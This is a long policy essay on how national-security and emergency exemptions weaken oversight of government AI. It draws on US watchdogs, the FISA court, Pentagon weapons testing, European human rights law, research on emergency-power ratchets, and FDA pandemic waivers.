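The law gave the dismissed officials little protection. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The Act requires 30 days' notice to Congress before a dismissal, and Reyes did not consider losing 30 days in the job an irreparable harm. A president who gives that notice can presumably dismiss any inspector general.

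Replacement inspectors general may lack independence from the administration they audit. Chris Fox, who became inspector general for the intelligence agencies in October 2025, had been a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Gabbard has since left that job, but Fox is still auditing the administration he worked for. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) found that most of Trump's replacements had close ties to the administration or raised other doubts about their independence.

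The White House budget office, OMB, also withheld all 2026 funding from CIGIE, the council that supports inspectors general, and later released only a fraction of it. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* requested only $22.5 million. The council hosts dozens of websites and hotlines for inspector general offices, so withholding the money could make it harder for an analyst to report a faulty model.

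### Congress and the surveillance court

The surveillance court has the most direct power of the six. Each year it reviews the rules for collection under Section 702, which lets agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that the FBI, NSA and CIA routinely search the intercepted material for Americans' calls and emails. An AI model that read those messages would therefore be working on data the court supervises.

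Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to colleagues that the court had found "major compliance problems" in March 2026. A senator said in the Congressional Record that the problems concerned searches for Americans and that the administration had appealed. The campaign group Demand Progress said the government had not kept an audit trail of the disputed searches. The court still let the programme continue until March 2027.

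The court learns of violations mainly from the government's own reports, and an agency cannot report what it did not record. The missing audit trail would matter even more if software had chosen the searches, because a human analyst might at least remember why she searched for someone.

The committees that knew about the ruling could not get it published. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked for its release within 15 days, and officials declined. As The American Prospect (2026) pointed out, they were free to do so because Cotton had blocked a quick vote on Wyden's proposal to require the release by law. In June, Wyden (2026) told other senators that they and their cleared staff could read a classified letter about the findings at the Senate's security office.

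Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline in surveillance law for declassifying the opinion then passed in mid-September. In late October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC has sued for the opinion and notes that the court's order is now the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

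Even a clear legal limit can fail if nobody enforces it. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' messages from this programme in some criminal investigations. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that the FBI never complied with this requirement.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine a classified counterterrorism programme and publish what it safely can. Trump removed several of its members in January 2025, leaving it without the quorum it needs to issue reports in its own name.

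Two of the members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a district judge found their removal unlawful, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

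On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The privacy board's members can still argue that their board only advises, whereas the commission enforces the law. Their case was still before the appeals court in November, when James urged the court to protect the board (2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

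The outcome also matters to Europeans. LeBlanc told Just Security that the EU's agreement to let personal data flow to American companies relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

### The testing office and its auditor

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. The law bars a major weapons programme from going into full production until the office has reported on its combat testing.

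In May 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered deep cuts to functions it called redundant or non-essential. Military Times (2025) reported that the office would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Members of the two armed services committees described the scale of the cuts in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

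| Pentagon testing office | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes on its oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Budget | – | Down almost 80% |

The office now has 46 people, some of them administrators, to cover 173 programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

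The office may overlook AI weapons bought through the "middle tier", a purchasing route for prototypes and equipment the Pentagon wants to field quickly. Only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes were on the office's list in February 2026. The office's staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid certain tests. If the launcher-hunting drone with a waiver took the same route, it could easily go without both the senior review and independent testing.

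Congress has objected, so far without much effect. It ordered the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The law requires such reports, and the members of Congress wrote a letter asking for them to be restored.

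They knew so much about the cuts because GAO, which has about 3,000 staff and audits the government for Congress, had investigated them. The administration argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch. On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, to lead GAO for 15 years (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money, and Ueland's boss had called GAO "hyper partisan".

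A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination by 1 December. But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, is keeping him out of a group vote on nominees, according to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end* (Heckman, 2026). If the Senate confirms Ueland, his willingness to publish audits like the one on the testing office will matter more to military AI than the size of GAO's staff.

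### Why lawsuits rarely fill the gap

A graduate student wrongly flagged by a classified model would struggle to get a ruling in an American court, because she would first have to show that the government had harmed her or was about to. In Clapper v Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups bringing it, who had no access to the classified evidence, could not show that anyone was intercepting their messages.

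Even if the student found proof, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss the entire case if the government cannot defend itself without that evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lost its challenge to NSA interception this way in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

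United States v Reynolds (1953), which established the modern state secrets privilege, concerned a safety failure. A bomber carrying secret equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it even though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but gave no real details of the secret equipment.

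A modern judge may ask to see more than the judges in Reynolds did. Prosecutors must also tell defendants when they use evidence from Section 702, and this notice brings some cases to court. But border officers who question the student because of a model's score don't have to tell her that they used it.

### European human rights law and AI

The European Convention on Human Rights still applies when the national security exclusion takes an AI system outside the AI Act. The most useful judgment under the Convention for AI is Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom (May 2021). It concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of messages and then searches them.

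The European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to reading them. The British law failed in three ways. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, authorised interception, warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and agencies could use search terms tied to a particular person without prior internal approval.

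The Court did not rule on AI, but its requirements could be adapted to a model that reads intercepted messages.

| Stage | What the Court requires | A possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| First authorisation | An independent body approves the purpose and scope, and knows the types of search terms | The body also approves the model's task and the score at which it flags someone |
| Searching for a known person | Someone inside the agency approves the search in advance, with reasons | An official approves each flag before an analyst sees the person's name |
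| Examination | The agency keeps records, and an independent body supervises its work | The records include the model's version, its score and the analyst's reasons for accepting it |
| Sharing and storage | The law limits how long the agency keeps material and who receives it | The limits also cover models trained on the messages |
| Later review | An independent body can hear complaints and make binding decisions | The body can rerun the model on stored samples to look for mistakes |

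Search terms are the hardest part to adapt. A judge can read a list of phone numbers, but a model may flag a message because of a combination of features that nobody chose. Approving the model once would also not be enough if engineers retrained it every week, so the independent body could require a new application whenever the error rate or the type of person flagged changed by more than a set amount.

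The Court did not prescribe an accuracy test. An agency would struggle to defend a model as proportionate if 99 in every 100 flags were wrong, but the judges would need someone to measure how many were wrong.

European review is also slow. The first applicants went to the Court in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the surveillance, and won eight years later. By then the UK had replaced the law, and an AI model could go through dozens of versions in a similar period.

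### Data protection and intelligence overseers in Europe

When private firms hold the data, data protection law gives Europeans a quicker remedy. Under La Quadrature du Net, EU law still covers these firms when a government orders them to hand over records. A regulator can inspect a firm, fine it or order it to delete data. The regulator can therefore limit the data that reaches an agency's model, although it may never learn what the agency does with that data.

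The UK applies a lighter set of data protection rules to the intelligence services. These rules restrict significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but allow them if another law requires or authorises them. A minister can also certify that national security requires an exemption from many of the rules.

In the Netherlands, a panel called the TIB must approve the intelligence services' most intrusive operations in advance, and ministers cannot overrule its refusals. A second body, the CTIVD, investigates what the services have done. In 2022 it reviewed software that automatically searches and combines online sources, including commercial collections of leaked data. It found that Dutch law did not regulate such an intrusive practice clearly enough. The CTIVD could reach this conclusion because it had examined the tools the services used, which an outside group could not have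 done.

In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan argued that governments must respect proportionality even where the AI Act does not apply. It proposed that Slovenia adopt a strict definition of national security uses, a public register of all government AI, and a system for immediately suspending any AI that violates rights. For intelligence tools, a closed register that a body like the CTIVD could inspect seems more realistic. The power to suspend a system would be useful with either kind of register, because it does not depend on publicity.

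### Legal reviews of new weapons

Military AI has one international check of its own. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also covers new "means or method of warfare".

More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, including the UK, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and India have not, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. Article 36 lets each government choose its own review procedure and does not require it to publish the result. No international body checks whether a review took place.

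The lawyers who carry out these reviews ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. Reliability matters because a weapon that strikes at random is unlawful. But Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so a weapon can be lawful and still work badly. If engineers reported that the drone looking for missile launchers correctly identified 90% of them in a desert, a lawyer relying on that figure might approve the drone for empty areas and tell commanders to keep it away from towns.

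Software also changes after the review. A government that took Article 36 seriously would repeat the review after any update that affected how the drone chose its targets, but each government decides for itself which updates require a new review. If a model only recommends targets to planners, a government may conclude that the model is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, and skip the review.

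### The missing engineers and incident reports

A proper evaluation of the NSA's model would need people who are cleared to read the messages, skilled enough to design a test, and independent enough to report a bad result. Surveillance court judges have clearances and independence, and can ask outside experts for advice, but they have no laboratory for testing models. The Dutch TIB has had a technical expert among its three members, but it decides on written requests and does not test software. The UK's AI Security Institute has the engineers, but its published tests mostly cover companies' models rather than the intelligence services' systems.

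The Pentagon's testing office came closest to combining all three, at least for weapons. Cuts to the office removed some of the expertise hardest to replace, since an engineer who understands both radar and machine learning can earn more elsewhere and may wait months for a new clearance.

None of these overseers routinely passes failure reports to civilian developers either, so warehouses that use the same camera software as drone crews would still have to find out for themselves that it works poorly in fog. The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill would help them only if the Pentagon also told the software's developer about the problem.

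Officials could object that an enemy would also want to know about the fog problem. They could still describe the fault to the developer without naming the place, the mission or the type of drone, and the developer could fix it before telling anyone else. Similarly, the government could have disclosed the Reynolds accident report's account of a missing heat shield without describing the secret equipment on board.

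### When secret oversight is stricter

Defenders of the exemptions can fairly argue that overseers with security clearances sometimes do more than civilian regulators. In 2016 the NSA told the surveillance court that its analysts had repeatedly broken the rules on searching collected data for information about Americans. The court delayed renewing Section 702 surveillance, and in 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and said it would delete most of the data it had collected that way. By comparison, no authority announced any enforcement of the AI Act's bans in their first year.

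Military testing can also be stricter than the civilian equivalent. The AI Act will let the makers of most listed high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A major American weapon, by contrast, has to undergo combat-like tests under a plan that an independent office approves, and its maker does not judge the results.

These examples are good evidence that secrecy and strict oversight are compatible. They do not justify removing civilian duties from a system that no one with a security clearance oversees. They also provide little evidence about the accuracy of AI, since the NSA's violations concerned which searches the rules allowed. The surveillance court was effective in 2017 because the agency had reported its own violations and needed the court's approval to continue. An intelligence service that builds a model from data it already holds may not need anyone's approval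 to use it.

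## What past emergencies did to rights and checks on government

Critics of AI exemptions fear a ratchet effect, in which governments keep exceptional powers after a crisis has passed. Weak oversight would matter less if governments reliably gave these powers up. Most AI exemptions are too new to test for this effect, but researchers have looked for it in wars, terrorist attacks, natural disasters and the Covid-19 pandemic.

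### Three theories of what a crisis leaves behind

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of the US government. Higgs argues that government expands suddenly in a crisis and then shrinks by less than it grew. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures, and a series of crises had eroded the traditional barriers to its growth.

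Higgs's ratchet works largely through people and their habits. A war produces agencies whose staff want to keep their jobs and court rulings that later governments can cite. Voters also come to expect more from the state. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who thought a society could not simply drop an experiment, because the experiment becomes part of its life.

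In *Accommodating Emergencies*, law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) rejected the theory that executive power grows during emergencies and doesn't shrink afterward. They argued that the theory doesn't explain why power would rise but not fall. They also found it implausible that rational people would keep agreeing to temporary powers if these always became permanent. They thought long-term changes in technology and population explained the growth of the executive better than emergencies did, and noted that individual rights may have grown too.

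*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) concluded that judges should almost always defer to the government in an emergency. Vermeule (2008) argued that executives usually gain power from legislatures in a crisis, but that opposition politicians have reasons to limit the transfer, so it need not be excessive.

It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but the agencies and precedents Higgs describes could be one. The point about rationality is weaker, because a legislator may know that a power could last for decades and still vote for it. Voters will punish her sooner for the next attack than for a slow loss of liberty.

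In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross, another law professor, questioned whether emergency and normal rule can be kept apart. He argued that emergency measures drift into ordinary law, and that powers aimed at outsiders eventually reach other people. He proposed that officials facing a catastrophe should, if they must, break the law openly and then ask the public to approve or punish what they did, so that the law would not have to be stretched to permit it. An urgency clause takes the opposite approach by making it lawful to act first.

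| Theory | What should happen after a crisis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs | Powers shrink, but stay above the level they would otherwise have reached | Powers regularly return to that level |
| Posner and Vermeule | Congress and the courts take powers back as the threat fades | Powers outlast the threat, and slower social changes do not explain why |
| Gross | Emergency measures turn up in ordinary law and reach new targets | Measures stay confined to the emergency and the people it concerned |

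### Do emergencies damage democracies?

States of emergency are common enough to study statistically. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one at the same time in early May 2020.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode, meaning to lose some of their democratic attributes, under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. These are relative risks, so if four in every 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, about six would erode under a state of emergency by the first estimate and about seven by the second. Both estimates are substantial, but the change between versions suggests that the size of the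 effect depends on choices in the analysis.

It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause the erosion. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency, so decline and emergencies would occur together even if emergency powers did no harm. Hungary fits this pattern. The Israel Democracy Institute dates its rapid decline to 2010, a decade before the pandemic. The campaign group Liberties says a special legal order during Covid then let the government rule by decree and suspend certain laws.

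After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan used a state of emergency to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution to give the president more power. He had already been pressuring judges and journalists before the coup attempt, but would have found it much harder to do all this so quickly under ordinary law.

Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem by comparing a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a disease and also make it worse. Statistical controls can account for a country's past record and wealth, but not for its president's intentions. The damage may also come from the crisis itself. The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively gives more weight to the repressive agencies that states build after terrorist attacks, and to the populist politics that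 follow, than to emergency powers.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner test, because no government can schedule an earthquake. Bjørnskov and Voigt, the two economists behind *State of Emergency*, studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power the government gains in an emergency, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Simplified, their main equation was:

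ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(people affected) + c × emergency powers + controls

The controls included income, population, type of government and the previous year's deaths. The two economists found a positive *c*, which means that when two disasters affect the same number of people, more of them die in the country whose constitution gives the government more power. After serious disasters, governments with more emergency powers also showed less respect for basic rights such as freedom from torture.

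Their explanation is that governments use the powers for purposes other than saving lives. But the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which fits poorly with that explanation. Countries with generous emergency clauses may also govern badly in other ways, and the random timing of earthquakes does not control for that.

### What the pandemic added

Covid-19 hit almost every country within a few months, so researchers could compare many governments' responses to one crisis. Edgell and colleagues at V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, built an index of governments' violations of democratic standards in 144 countries between March 2020 and June 2021. These include discriminatory measures, emergency measures without a time limit, and restrictions on parliament or the media. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, notes that others have used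 the index widely.

An early analysis from the same group found no evidence that violating these standards improved public health. This weakens the claim that governments had to give up democratic safeguards to save lives, at least in a pandemic. The index records what governments did during the crisis, so it cannot show by itself whether the violations lasted.

The institute also published a rating of how likely each democracy was to decline. The coding scheme in the V-Dem brief of April 2020 took account of whether a country was already becoming less democratic. That is sensible in a warning system, but it makes the rating circular as evidence that emergencies cause decline.

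Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law contributed to the risk. Their earlier work counted an emergency as unconstitutional if the government broke the rules on declaring it, exceeded its powers during it or let it run past its maximum term. One possible reason for the finding is that independent courts and journalists uncover breaches that would stay hidden elsewhere. Another is that democratic governments in a hurry ignored their own rules, which, unlike the first, would be a failure of safeguards.

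The coronavirus pandemic disrupted elections less than many people feared. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Most postponements came in the first few months, and every democracy that postponed a vote between January and August 2020 set a new date.

### How quickly rights recover

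The most direct test of whether emergencies do lasting damage to rights and checks on government is *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). It examined 850 emergencies and measured how long each country took to regain its earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, but others took a long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gives the executive more power in an emergency.

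This result counts against both the theory that every crisis has permanent effects and the claim that governments always give up emergency powers afterward. It gives some support to a limited version of the ratchet, in which governments keep these powers longest where they have most to lose by giving them up. As with the disaster study, though, countries that grant large emergency powers may differ in other ways that slow their recovery.

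National scores can also fail to reflect what matters most to the people affected. A country might regain its old civil liberties rating even though its police kept one new power to search homes. A score might also stay low after emergency powers have ended because of an unrelated corruption scandal.

Part of the problem may be how constitutions are written. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative piece on a law journal's blog, argues that constitutions give far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end.

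### The US Supreme Court in wartime

If judges defer to the government during a war, a power may survive because they did not stop it at the start. In *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues tested for this deference in 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases from 1941 to 2001. The court decided 23% of them while the country was at war.

To account for differences between wartime and peacetime cases and judges, Epstein and colleagues matched each wartime case with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as the court's ideological balance, the lower court's ruling and the importance of the case. They attributed the remaining difference in outcomes to war.

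In cases unrelated to the war, a person claiming a violation of rights was about ten percentage points less likely to win. The court has sided with such claimants about half the time on average, so they lost roughly one in five cases they would otherwise have won. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during Vietnam.

In cases that arose from the war itself, Epstein and colleagues found no detectable effect of war on the rulings. They suggest that the justices avoided weighing liberty against security in these cases and asked instead whether Congress had authorised what the president did. But only 62 cases arose from a war, too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also compared wartime rulings with rulings on the same kind of dispute after the war, so they would have missed any deference to wartime measures that was just as strong once the war had ended.

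A wartime ruling can outlast the war as a precedent. This is the clearest way a court could turn a temporary mood into permanent law, and it can happen without anyone abusing power. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein et al., 2005) suggests that judges consider giving less weight to principles the court established in ordinary cases decided during a war.

*Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed, 2012) examines more than 2,000 Supreme Court cases involving the federal government between 1933 and 2007. It singles out cases that the solicitor general, the government's top courtroom lawyer, argued in person, treating this as a sign that the case mattered to the president. When such a case turned on the meaning of a statute, justices were about 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime than in peacetime. There was no clear difference on constitutional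 questions. Because Congress can amend a statute, this kind of deference should be easier to undo than a constitutional ruling, provided Congress acts.

Howell and Ahmed also tested for a ratchet by comparing rulings shortly before and after wars began and ended. Justices were 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to side with the government just after a war began than just before. When wars ended, they seemed to become more critical of the government again in statutory cases, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But those estimates were imprecise, and Howell and Ahmed accept that they cannot rule out a ratchet.

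### France's state of emergency, 2015 to 2017

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. The emergency could last only 12 days without parliament's approval, so the government went to parliament within a week. Deputies voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency by three months and widen some of its powers.

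The interior minister could now put people under house arrest, and prefects, who represent the government in each region, could order searches of homes at any hour. Neither needed a judge's approval beforehand. They needed only serious reasons to think that someone's behaviour threatened security and public order, and did not have to show a link to terrorism.

The government soon used these powers on people who had nothing to do with the attacks. Before the Paris climate summit that December, it put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, let the measures stand because the terrorist threat was already stretching the police. Gross had predicted 12 years earlier that emergency powers would spread in this way.

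Other checks worked better. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down the power to copy data from computers and phones during searches, because the law gave the people affected too little protection. Parliament restored the power that summer but required a judge to authorise any use of the data. Hollande also wanted to write the state of emergency into the constitution, but dropped the plan in March 2016 when the two houses of parliament could not agree on a related proposal to strip convicted terrorists of their nationality.

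Parliament extended the emergency six times, each time for a reason that was hard to dismiss on its own. The third extension covered the European football championship and the fifth covered the 2017 elections. On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

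The last extension gave the new president, Emmanuel Macron, time to pass an anti-terrorism law to replace the state of emergency. He signed it on 30 October 2017, and the emergency ended two days later. The law put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law.

| Power | During the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | A prefect could order it alone | A judge must approve it first, and it must serve to prevent terrorism |
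| Restricting a person's movements | House arrest for up to 12 hours a day, with up to three daily visits to the police | The person must stay in an area at least as large as a municipality and report at most once a day, for up to 12 months |
| Closing premises | Officials could close meeting places of any kind | Officials can close places of worship that incite terrorism, for up to six months |
| Security zones | Prefects could restrict movement and residence in an area | Police can search people entering a zone around a likely terrorist target |

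The four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

None of the three theories fits perfectly. Higgs's ratchet correctly predicts that some powers survive. Posner and Vermeule could point out that judges regained control over searches and that the harshest form of house arrest ended. Gross's account fits best, because parliament ended the emergency by making some of its powers part of ordinary law.

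The Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2024) recommends that democracies approve permanent changes only after normal politics has returned. In 2017, France's parliament instead voted on a law making permanent changes while the emergency was still in force. In France's defence, voters had just elected a new president and parliament, and deputies debated the bill for months.

It is also hard to know what France would have done without the emergency. Britain did not declare a state of emergency when it introduced control orders for terrorism suspects in 2005. A French government facing repeated attacks might well have passed something like the 2017 law anyway, perhaps with less experience of what the powers could do and fewer court rulings to limit them.

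### Powers that governments gave back

Britain introduced compulsory identity cards at the start of the Second World War to help with conscription, rationing and security. The cards stayed in use after the war ended in 1945, and police regularly asked for them at routine stops. In December 1950 Clarence Willcock, a London motorist, refused to show his. The High Court upheld his conviction the following year, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law for purposes Parliament had not intended. Winston Churchill's government abolished the cards in February 1952.

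This is good evidence against an automatic ratchet, though Britain took almost seven years to give up the power. The numbers on the cards also stayed in use as patients' numbers in the National Health Service. That was harmless enough, but it shows that a government can repeal a power and keep the records created under it.

Two differences help explain why Britain's cards disappeared and France's powers survived. The war had a clear end, while nobody could announce that terrorism was over. The cards also annoyed almost everyone, including the government's own voters, whereas the French house searches affected a few thousand households, many of them Muslim, and most voters noticed no inconvenience.

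Emergency rule ended much faster in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers entered the parliament building. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against it, and the government lifted martial law about six hours after it began. In El Salvador, by contrast, the state of emergency that the president declared against gangs in March 2022 has been extended repeatedly, according to The Recursive.

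South Korea's parliament showed that it could stop an abuse of emergency powers at the start. The episode is weaker evidence of whether such powers outlast an emergency, because martial law lasted only six hours, too short for any agency to build on the new powers or come to depend on them.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

Many exemptions in AI law are not tied to an emergency. The EU's national security exclusion has been part of the AI Act from the start and has no end date, so intelligence services were never subject to safeguards under the Act that could be restored. Past emergencies are a better comparison for exemptions that depend on urgency, such as the Article 46 derogation, the clause that lets police act before asking a judge, and the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons.

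Studies have found that larger emergency powers take longer to reverse. That is a reason to worry more about the Pentagon's open-ended waiver than about the EU's urgency clause, which has a 24-hour deadline. But the studies compared whole constitutions rather than individual clauses, so they support this only by analogy.

The contrast between Britain and France probably matters more. British governments came under pressure over identity cards because millions of people had to carry one. Public irritation helped end that wartime power, but it will do little to end a secret AI exemption, because people rarely learn that a classified model has flagged them.

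The court studies are relevant to cases like Anthropic's, in which the D.C. Circuit interpreted a statute in the government's favour during a war. But Howell and Ahmed studied the Supreme Court, and an earlier study they describe, by Tom Clark, found that federal appeals judges were significantly more likely to rule against the government in noncriminal cases during wartime. Neither result can explain why particular judges ruled as they did. The risk from precedent is clearer, because an agency could rely on the Anthropic ruling in peacetime to exclude another company.

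The studies measure elections, press freedom, court rulings and respect for basic rights, so they cannot show how emergencies affect the technical quality of AI systems. A government could score perfectly on all of these measures while its police used a face recognition system that nobody had tested in poor light.

Technical safeguards may also recover in a different way than rights do. A parliament can end house arrest with one vote, but restoring a duty to test AI systems achieves little if the testing office has lost its engineers or nobody kept the data. However, engineers can still run some missed tests later if someone kept the images from the emergency search.

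## What past security and emergency waivers did to safety rules

Governments have also set aside technical safety rules in emergencies or for national security. Waivers of rules on medicines, air pollution and nuclear plants are closer precedents for AI exemptions than house arrest or postponed elections, because they let someone sell a product or run a plant without a test, limit or inspection that would normally apply. Some of their results are also easier to measure.

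### Tests, a drug and vaccines in 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved medical product once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it. This emergency use authorisation lowers the standard of evidence. The FDA normally needs reasonable assurance that a diagnostic test is safe and effective, but in an emergency it needs only a reasonable belief that the test "may be effective", according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. The likely benefits must also outweigh the risks. The FDA can revoke the authorisation if a product stops meeting these criteria, according to JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020).

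Even under this lower standard, FDA staff review the evidence before anyone sells the product. On 16 March 2020 the agency dropped that review for Covid-19 antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus. Companies could sell the tests without submitting any data, as long as they checked the tests' accuracy themselves, notified the FDA and warned users not to diagnose Covid from the test alone.

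The number of manufacturers that had notified the FDA rose from 37 at the end of March to 164 at the end of April, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. Oakes (2021) reported in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* that some manufacturers had falsified their data or made false claims. Meanwhile, governments and employers were considering using the tests to decide who could safely return to work.

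When few people have had a disease, false positives can outnumber true ones, as in the example of the NSA's surveillance model. If 5% of people have had Covid, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result to 15% of the others, about three in four people who test positive will not have had the virus.

The FDA restored its review on 4 May, seven weeks after dropping it. Manufacturers had to apply for authorisation within ten business days and include their data, and the agency threatened to name those that did not, RAPS reported. Two FDA officials, Shah and Shuren, presented the change in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* as part of a continuing effort to balance risks and benefits. The following year, Shuren and a colleague called the March policy "flawed". By then the FDA had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign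 firms on an import inspection list, according to Quartz.

One safeguard became stronger when government scientists began measuring the accuracy of antibody tests themselves. Fierce Biotech reported that the federal government had never before done its own evaluation of a diagnostic product to help FDA reviewers. But removing an inaccurate test from the market did not correct the results it had already given.

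On 28 March 2020, after a review based on thin evidence, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for certain hospital patients with Covid who could not join a clinical trial. Rick Bright, who had led the federal agency that requested the authorisation, objected that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the doses, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

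The FDA (2020) revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Ten days earlier, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, had announced that the drug did not save lives. About 26% of the patients who received it had died within 28 days, compared with about 24% of those who received the usual care. The emergency authorisation could not have produced this finding, because it covered patients outside trials and gave doctors no similar group to compare them with. The FDA could correct its decision partly because researchers in another country had insisted on a proper experiment.

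For vaccines, the FDA asked for much more than the legal minimum. In October 2020 it told manufacturers that it expected large trials and a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group caught Covid with symptoms, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Outside experts debated the data in public on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. It granted full approval in August 2021.

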